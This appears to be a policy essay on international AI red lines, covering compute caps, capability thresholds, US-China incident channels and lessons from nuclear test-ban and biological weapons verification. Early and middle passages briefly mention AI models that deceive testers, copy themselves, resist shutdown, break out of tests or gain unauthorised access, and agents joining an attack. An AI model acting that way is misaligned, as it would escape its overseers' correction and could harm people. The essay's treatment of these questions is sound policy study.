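OpenAI's leaders treat superintelligence as a scale. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities, with safeguards in place before systems cross successive thresholds. Their proposal would permit some of what Miotti wants to forbid, and every threshold would need its own definition. Miotti's definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can be sure that a system is beyond control until someone has tried to control it and failed. A useful ban would therefore have to apply at some earlier point.

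"Loss of control" is just as vague. The London experts used the heading for models that deceive their testers, copy themselves, resist being shut down, or improve faster than people can monitor. Some of these are single acts and others are trends. If an agent breaks out of a test and its developer stops it the next day, one government could call that a loss of control and another could call it a security incident. The Call for Control does not settle such cases, since a company can direct a system that it cannot properly oversee.

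### Whether "red line" means more than good policy

Critics of the Global Call argue that a red line needs a trigger everyone can identify and a drastic response when someone crosses it. They think the campaign's definition of a red line would fit almost any law about AI, so its demand amounts to little more than a request for good policy with clear triggers.

They wrote deliberately bad prohibitions in the same form, including one on AI systems that take water from communities with shortages, and argued that nothing in the campaign's definition would exclude these. They added that AI systems have already crossed several of the red lines the campaign gives as examples, since governments use AI for mass surveillance and chatbots pass as people.

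Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, one of the organisers, replied that the call was only a first step. He argued that putting specific lines in the text would probably have ended the project, because even the core team was unsure of the wording and thought some versions would do harm. He also denied that the demand was generic. The signatories want international prohibitions with enforcement, and neither a law in one American state nor a duty to run tests would be enough.

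Segerie took some of his concrete examples from OpenAI's own safety rules. The company had committed to halt further development until it had adequate safeguards if a model produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. It would also halt if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Segerie also suggested banning the release of any system that an international expert panel gave a non-trivial probability of killing everyone.

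The OpenAI examples answer part of the criticism, because each has a trigger and a consequence. But they have little salience, because a fifth of the time is no more natural a stopping point than a quarter. Segerie accepted that such lines often lack a natural stopping point but said states should create one anyway. Safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft also rely on arbitrary numbers, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and he did not think adding a zero would matter much.

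The comparison is weaker between rival states. An aviation regulator can impose its number on an airline, but no regulator stands above the United States and China. Washington and Moscow did accept arbitrary ceilings on nuclear launchers for decades, but they had written the figures down and could count each other's launchers. An arbitrary AI threshold would need to be similarly precise and measurable to make up for its lack of salience. The critics are also right that, until the campaign chooses its lines, its supporters may be backing quite different bans.

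### Whether governments and publics see the same line

The London workshop loosely resembled Schelling's prize test, except that its participants could talk to each other. They arrived at seven areas of risk, compared with six in the campaign's earlier workshops. The new list separates control of critical infrastructure from cyberattack and adds human rights and justice. No specific line had full consensus. Agreement was strongest on independent testing before release, and participants broadly preferred gradual changes through existing laws to an ambitious new treaty.

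The experts agreed more on subjects and procedures than on where to draw a line. They thought any universal line on self-improvement and loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate. Because the organisers did not attribute remarks to speakers, outsiders cannot tell whether participants from rival countries favoured the same bans.

Governments are further apart. Japan and India also stayed out of the Call for Control, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days before the launch, President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. But the day after his vow, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. The two governments can apparently agree that some AI events would worry them both without agreeing on which acts to forbid.

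Americans prefer human control to faster AI development by eight to one, according to a poll in The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). But this preference does little to single out a particular line, because it could support any of the five test lines or ordinary product regulation.

The same is true of the October 2025 open letter against superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed. They may have found it easier to sign the same text because "superintelligence" has no agreed meaning. The poll also covered only Americans, and Schelling thought the most important audience for a limit was the adversary, who has to recognise it and decide how to respond.

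## Thresholds and proxies where AI capability rises continuously

The fifth test line, on training and automated self-improvement, needs a threshold, but AI capability rises continuously, with no natural place to set one. Developers improve models in small steps, so the best system a rule permits is almost the same as the weakest one it forbids. A government that caught its rival slightly over the limit would have to threaten serious consequences over a difference no user would notice. The rival could reply that its own measurements were lower, or reopen the question of why the limit was set there. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban avoided most of these problems by drawing their line where other states could see a breach, but AI training has no equally obvious boundary.

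Drafters can set a red line using a capability threshold or a proxy. A capability threshold applies once tests show that a system can do a specified thing, such as guide a beginner through making a virus. A proxy is something easier to observe that states limit instead of the thing they fear. For AI, the usual proxy is training compute.

### Thresholds read from tests

A capability threshold targets the danger itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but proposed compute limits because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Capability tests therefore come too late for a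 rule that requires permission before training. A developer can test a model during training and stop when its scores approach the limit, but if the model passes the limit between two tests, the forbidden system already exists as a set of files.

AI companies have the most practice with such thresholds. OpenAI's safety rules sort models into levels for each area of risk. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. When Segerie defended the Global Call, he borrowed a trigger based on unknown software flaws, which is close to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

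Tests often do not show which level a model has reached. A high score shows that the model can do something, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Companies that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may therefore classify the model at the higher level as a precaution.

OpenAI's ratings of its models' cybersecurity capabilities rose from High to Critical within seven months. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

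This can work within one company, which bears the consequences of its own caution and decides which safeguards are enough, but it would be harder between rival states. If a treaty banned every system for which inspectors could not rule out a dangerous ability, American and Chinese inspectors could block almost any advanced model the other country built, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. If the treaty required proof of the ability, developers could pass by testing lightly. OpenAI's top level also triggers precautions, not a ban. A treaty that turned it into a prohibition would have banned a product that the company started releasing the same week.

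### Compute as a proxy

Compute is a practical proxy because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, and because it is a single number in the same unit for everyone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to build and use. They studied limits on the size of training runs instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify what a good safety case would contain.

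Existing law uses compute to decide which models deserve closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) poses systemic risk, and it places extra obligations on the developer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither rule banned any training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes such thresholds as a useful first screen but argues that they are not enough on their own. The choice of number matters more for a ban, because a threshold set too low would stop some harmless models altogether instead of only adding paperwork.

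Treaty proposals have not converged on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four specify thresholds. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27, so the highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. All of these figures are powers of ten, so they stand out somewhat, as round numbers do. But people taking Schelling's prize test would still do badly even if they agreed to write down a power of ten, because they would have several plausible ones to choose from.

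MIRI's draft is the strictest of the four. Training runs under 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, could do that much computing in about a week. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a government would have to report the run in advance and hand over the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, the run would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body had granted an exemption, for example for medical technology.

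The ban would start below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. As a precedent for a cap below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. But their cap would restrict products that private companies sell, so those companies would have reason to lobby against it.

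### How a compute cap drifts

A fixed cap on compute allows more capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, a trend known as algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C allows as much capability as C × g^t would have allowed at the start. To hold the permitted capability constant, states would have to lower the cap to C / g^t.

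Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about 3 for g. At that rate, a developer under a cap of 10^26 FLOP could train a model after one year that would originally have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years one that would have needed 9 × 10^26. To keep capability constant, states would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after the first year and 1.1 × 10^25 after the second.

The rate may be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 6 per year, which would cut the two-year figure to about 2.8 × 10^24. A second calculation in the same paper, based on the models with the best algorithms, gives about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10^26 FLOP over two years.

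| Yearly gain from algorithms | What the unchanged cap allows, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 40 times | 1.6 × 10^29 | 6.3 × 10^22 |

In the last row, states would have to lower the cap to a level that the 16-chip cluster could reach in about six weeks. The estimate of 40 is the top of a wide range, so nobody should plan on it, but a negotiator could not dismiss it.

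The range is wide because the rate depends on how much capability rises with training compute, which is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats a model's capability as depending on the logarithm of its training compute, with slope k, and on the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms added 0.297 units of capability a year. Dividing this by a k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6. If k were half as large, the factor would be about 34. The paper calls its central estimate highly uncertain, largely because of k.

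The figure of 3 is no more certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. In very small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade could have been only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. The gains were also uneven. At 2023 compute levels, 72 per cent of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing older networks called LSTMs with the Transformer, the basis of today's language models.

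A treaty that cut the cap by a fixed fraction every year would therefore be too strict in years with little progress and too loose after a breakthrough. The small-scale result also raises the possibility that a cap would slow the drift, if some improvements only help in large runs. This is speculative, because every proposed cap is many millions of times larger than those small runs.

Cheaper hardware lets more organisations afford to reach the cap, though it does not change how much capability a given number of FLOP produces. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would make a given capability roughly 15 times cheaper after two years. Governments would have to watch many more organisations, including some in countries outside the agreement.

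MIRI's draft treaty would let the technical body change the thresholds without a new treaty. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, to slow the rise in what can be trained under the cap. If that ban failed entirely, it would take about four years at the threefold rate, or two and a half at the sixfold rate, for a training run at the 10^24 cap to match a 10^26 run today. The draft therefore depends on the research ban, but "research that advances towards superintelligence" is the kind of vague wording that a numerical cap was supposed to avoid.

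### What a training count misses

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further on a special task, giving it tools, or connecting it to software that lets it act over many steps. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators allow for such improvements by setting the limit about ten times lower than they otherwise would. It argues that these improvements will probably have a ceiling for the foreseeable future and that some of them work better on larger models. If so, a cap on initial training would still restrain them. But algorithmic progress would use up the tenfold margin in about two years at the threefold rate and in 15 months at the sixfold rate, even if nobody improved a finished model.

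MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant for models that exist before the treaty begins. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall the downloaded copies, but they could forbid large modifications.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a broader count of training compute. A model's total includes any later training and the compute used to prepare the data for it. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, the small model's total also includes the larger one's. This closes a loophole, but inspectors would need a reliable history of every model, including those that companies built from downloaded files.

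Compute used at run time is harder to capture. A model can often do better if it works through a problem at length, or tries it many times and picks the best answer. According to Ansari, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers once might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. If that is right, a developer could train a model with a hundredth of the compute a cap allows and still reach the capability the cap was meant to prevent. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counted compute at run time.

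Two of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* try to fill this gap with a limit on processing speed. *Keep the Future Human* uses 10^20 FLOP per second as its example, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and the other proposal's limit is ten times lower. A treaty with a speed limit would have to define what counts as one system. Nearly 700 autonomous agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. If each agent counted as a separate system, the group as a whole could run far above the limit.

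### Whether an arbitrary number is good enough

Segerie argues that states can create a stopping point where no natural one exists, and this also applies to compute caps. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49, but a limit of 50 works because drivers know it and the police can measure it. The ceilings that Washington and Moscow accepted on nuclear launchers were just as arbitrary. The 1991 START treaty, for example, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side mainly needed to know that the other was under the same ceiling.

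Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes about what words mean. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty still led to disputes about compliance. The United States spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the two sides disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from seismic readings. Monitoring compute would create similar disputes if inspectors had to infer the size of a training run from indirect evidence.

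Small breaches of a compute cap would do little harm. At the sixfold and threefold annual rates of algorithmic progress, a developer who exceeded the cap by 10 per cent would gain about as much capability as better algorithms deliver in three to five weeks. Even doubling the permitted compute would gain only about five to eight months. States could therefore tolerate some measurement error, as the police do with speeding. But a rival could repeatedly exceed the cap by amounts too small to justify a confrontation, much as states did in the small seizures that Altman studied.

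Compute caps differ most from launcher limits in how their effect changes over time. A ceiling on launchers set in 1994 still limited much the same thing ten years later, because missiles had changed little. A fixed compute cap would permit more capable, and potentially much more dangerous, systems each year.

Governments can also correct a speed limit after looking at accident figures. They might be unable to correct a cap meant to prevent the loss of human control once it has failed, so they have to guess low when they set it. A low cap is more burdensome, and companies that see no danger yet will press governments to raise it.

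An arbitrary number could be good enough for an AI line only if states also agreed how to change it. If the cap stays the same whenever the parties fail to agree, the systems it permits become more capable over time, which favours whoever wants to build them. Drafters could reverse this by making the cap fall on a schedule unless both sides vote to keep it. But frequent changes also weaken a line. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who gives up 50 per cent for 49 is expected to keep conceding. Each vote on the cap would also let a government argue that the previous figure had been too cautious.

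### Liu Chong's case for graded responses

Liu Chong argued that AI develops too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He thought the United States and China should set aside abstract red lines and build a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes. Liu heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal became public at the end of September 2026, just after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post.

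To do this, the two governments would first need a common vocabulary. Liu wanted them to agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. He expected them to keep competing and wanted a minimum of risk management that could continue while they did. He did not ask them to adopt the same industrial policy or share model parameters.

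China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, published a similar proposal. A joint committee of officials and outside experts would maintain a list of warning signs and capability tests and update it as models changed.

A government that grades its responses is less likely to be caught bluffing than one that draws a single line, because it can more credibly threaten a small response to a small step than a drastic one. Graded responses also require less certainty about where the danger begins, because the policy does not depend entirely on one figure. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work in much the same way within one company.

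But a graded system still needs thresholds. Somebody has to decide the point at which developers must stop training, and each lower level also has a boundary that rivals could dispute. If the two governments adjusted the levels over time, a state accused of going too far could say that the levels needed adjusting again. Liu's plan is therefore more promising as a way to build agreement than as a prohibition. His call for American companies to lead in disclosing AI risks is also likely to be contentious in Washington, since most of their leading models are closed.

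The planned incident channel will raise the same questions on a smaller scale, because the two governments need a threshold for notifying each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is closer to a yes-or-no event but could produce many minor reports, while Chan's would produce fewer reports but require a judgement about how much harm is serious. A mistake would mean an unnecessary call or a late one, so the two governments could start with an imperfect threshold and revise it after real incidents.

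## Detecting a breach in nuclear testing and biological weapons

Even an exact threshold does little good if a state can cross it in secret. Suppose a state would gain g by cheating and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Its expected loss is pL, so a state that weighs only these factors holds back when pL exceeds g. To deter it, the chance of detection must exceed one quarter if the loss is four times the gain, and one half if the loss is only twice the gain.

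The loss depends on how other states respond to a breach. If they respond to only half of the breaches they detect, the expected loss halves, and in the first example p must exceed one half. Detection also doesn't deter a state that wants others to know about its breach. North Korea announced all six of its nuclear tests, presumably because it valued a proven weapon more than it feared sanctions.

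Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version from a model of one state that might arm and another that watches it. In their model, a deal without inspections can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side measures the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that work. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. On the left, S is the value the deal creates, which the watching state can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. τ is the chance that spies or satellites notice the work, and δ discounts the future slightly.

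The term in square brackets corresponds to p. It is larger than τ because the model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, which is more realistic for a fleet of bombers than for a store of anthrax. With λ at 0.1 and τ at 0.2, the term equals 0.28, just enough to restrain a state whose loss is four times its gain.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a state that keeps the rules still faces a chance q of punishment. It then loses qL on average by complying and gains g − pL by cheating, so it complies only when (p − q)L exceeds g. If L is four times g and q is 0.1, p must exceed 0.35. More sensitive monitoring may not help, because it can raise q along with p.

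False alarms can easily outnumber real ones when breaches are rare. A monitoring network might flag nine in ten nuclear tests and one in twenty earthquakes of similar size. In a region with a thousand such earthquakes for every test, it would flag about 50 earthquakes for each test. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test near its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists traced the tremor to the floor of the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres away, but the CIA did not announce until November that an expert panel had ruled out a nuclear explosion.

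### How the test bans followed the sensors

A nuclear test in the open air is very hard to hide. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific, and Washington soon concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded its first bomb. By the late 1950s negotiators were discussing a ban on all tests, but the instruments of the time could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union, which saw inspections as a cover for spying, would allow no more than three.

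The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a violation from outside the other's territory. It permits underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays within the country. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) credits the treaty to protests about the effects of testing on health and the environment. The protests help explain why governments wanted a ban, and perhaps also why they accepted underground tests, which release much less fallout. But the two sides had been negotiating a complete ban and gave it up when they could not agree on inspections. The nuclear powers went on developing new weapons through underground tests.

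The 1974 treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, avoided the problem of telling small explosions from earthquakes. Instead, each side had to measure how large the other's explosions were. Seismologists estimate this from the strength of the tremor, using a standard relation for hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton explosion should give a magnitude of about 6.1. But the constant in the formula, 4.45, depends on the ground. The ground beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than that beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula fitted to Nevada overestimates Soviet yields. If an analyst's constant is too low by 0.35, a lawful 150-kiloton explosion looks like one of about 440 kilotons.

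Such uncertainties fed the American accusations of the 1980s. Michael Krepon recalled in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty sat in the Senate while officials argued about Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and two years later the treaty came into force with stronger verification provisions. The 150-kiloton limit was precise from the beginning, but the two countries took 16 years to agree on how to measure explosions against it.

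### A complete ban with incomplete detection

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network detects tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. Only the radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the network, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating in February 2026. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

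The treaty also provides for inspectors, but they cannot work until it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. So far 35 of them have ratified, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States and China have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now the inspectors can only practise. In November 2026 about 250 experts searched the Namibian desert for traces of an imaginary test, the third such exercise since 2008, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

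The network's planners wanted it to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that it can now detect an explosion of 500 tonnes, a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

A state can make a nuclear explosion look smaller than it is. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tightly in the rock, which carries the shock outwards. In a "decoupled" test, it explodes inside a large chamber, and much less of the shock reaches distant sensors (US National Nuclear Security Administration, 2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences on the size of this effect. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was 70-fold, in a salt dome. In rock, the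 reduction would be 20- to 40-fold.

The table applies the standard relation to these figures. It is only a rough guide for very small explosions and for other kinds of ground.

| Explosion | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, not muffled | 1,000 tonnes | 4.45 |
| The network's worldwide limit | 500 tonnes | 4.2 |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 20-fold in rock | 50 tonnes | 3.5 |
| 1 kiloton, muffled 40-fold in rock | 25 tonnes | 3.2 |
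| 1 kiloton, muffled 70-fold in salt | 14 tonnes | 3.1 |

A muffled 1-kiloton test would be well below the smallest size that the network can detect everywhere. In theory, a state could hide a 35-kiloton test in a salt chamber, where muffling would reduce the signal seventyfold, to that of a 500-tonne explosion. But a larger explosion needs a larger chamber, and digging one for tens of kilotons would be difficult to hide from satellites.

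Detection can also be much better at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. Liang quotes a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin that put the possible detection limit there at a few tonnes or less.

Small tests are also less useful. According to the Academy's study, explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its designs. In the inequality, p falls as a test gets smaller, but so does g. A ban can therefore tolerate a gap in detection if undetected violations are worth little to the violator. The gap still matters, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size.

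Negotiators understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, "supercritical" chain reaction, an interpretation known as zero yield. A state may compress plutonium with explosives as long as the chain reaction dies out. If the reaction becomes self-sustaining, the experiment breaks the ban, even if it releases nuclear energy equal to only a few kilograms of TNT. Distant seismometers cannot distinguish the two kinds of experiment. Floyd acknowledged that the monitoring network would never register yields close to zero, because it was not designed to. He looks to the treaty's other measures, such as consultations and inspections, to address tests too small for the network to register.

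### The disputed event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking the test ban. DiNanno said that China had muffled its explosions to hide them and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

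The CTBTO answered the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this answer when he rejected the accusation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). On 17 February the United States released more details. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a remote station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tiny tremor, which American officials put at magnitude 2.75.

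In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, so the CTBTO could not confidently identify their cause from that data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move it sideways. This pointed towards an explosion, but earthquakes can look similar, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

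By the standard relation, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. If the explosion was muffled 20- to 40-fold in rock, the real yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. The American account is therefore possible, but a much smaller unmuffled explosion or a minor earthquake could have produced the same magnitude, so the calculation cannot establish whether a nuclear test took place.

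The CTBTO cannot investigate further without inspections, and the delay since 2020 has made an investigation harder, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for after an underground test mostly decay within months. A 2020 State Department report also complained that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors in the country, which might have helped, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a Polish analysis.

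The United States may hold secret evidence that would settle the matter. Without seeing it, other governments have to decide how far to trust Washington, which has its own interest in the answer. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the accusation a pretext for resuming tests. An unproven breach can therefore weaken a red line almost as much as a proven one if it gives a rival a reason to stop complying.

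The moratorium has survived so far, with no state having openly resumed nuclear tests by early December 2026. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* noted in November that none of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested since the 1990s, though Russia has warned that it would test if the United States did. In late November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *زعيم كوريا الشمالية يدعو لتوسيع نشر الأسلحة النووية التكتيكية* reported that North Korea had not tested since 2017.

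On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a large charge of chemical explosive in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests. The experiment may eventually make such tests easier to detect. But the US government has still not said clearly whether it will resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

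Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well nuclear monitoring had worked and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, including the test-ban network. Undiscovered breaches would not appear in this record. The disputed event of 2020, which became public after his review, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system has failed.

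### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection regime. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Breaches would be hard to detect even with inspections. The treaty allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines, so a breach depends partly on how much a laboratory makes and why. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and neither produces a signal that distant sensors could pick up.

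The Soviet Union was a founding sponsor of the Biological Weapons Convention, together with the United States and Britain, but it expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty came into force. It did so behind a civilian front organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet leaders believed they were gaining a weapon that their rivals had given up, and they had little reason to expect anyone to prove what they were doing.

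The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

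Outsiders took well over a decade to establish that a very large breach had occurred, and an accident and a defector did more to expose it than any procedure in the treaty. By the time Yeltsin confirmed it, the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the government that had cheated faced little punishment. In the inequality, p was low, and L was small even after others learned of the breach.

Without checks, it was also hard for a country that complied to prove it. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was still secretly making biological weapons until he visited American sites in 1991. A state that assumes its rival is cheating has less reason to value the agreement and can regard its own cheating as a defence.

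Comparing these two treaties does not isolate the effect of detection, because biological weapons differ from nuclear tests in other ways. Most parties to the biological weapons convention appear to have complied even though nobody could check them, but many probably had little use for such weapons. The Soviet case suggests that a powerful state may break the ban if it wants the weapon and expects to keep it secret.

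### Why states refuse inspections

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal must reveal enough about a state's weapons to convince its rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival could attack it more effectively. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal can work, even though both sides would be better off without the arms race.

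Suppose a state has 40 military bases and could hide a banned weapon at any one of them. Inspectors who visit ten bases at random have a one in four chance of finding it, so a rival that insists on better odds needs at least eleven visits. If the state fears that an enemy who had seen more than five of its bases could destroy its forces in a surprise attack, it will refuse that many, and the two governments will fail to agree even though both may be acting sensibly.

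Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three sets of cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors who were looking for weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the information to overthrow him, not because he was hiding weapons. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 invasion. The inequality does not account for the danger that a state fearing inspectors for other reasons can look exactly like one that is cheating.

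Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed weaknesses in its forces, while France would not rely on limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they expected to reveal few secrets.

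Other scholars argue that arms control is rare because of domestic politics, since hawks in each country oppose any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case because their opponents cannot offer enough inspection to reassure them. That seems right for many Cold War talks, though it is hard to know whether committed hawks would have accepted a deal with better inspections or asked for more.

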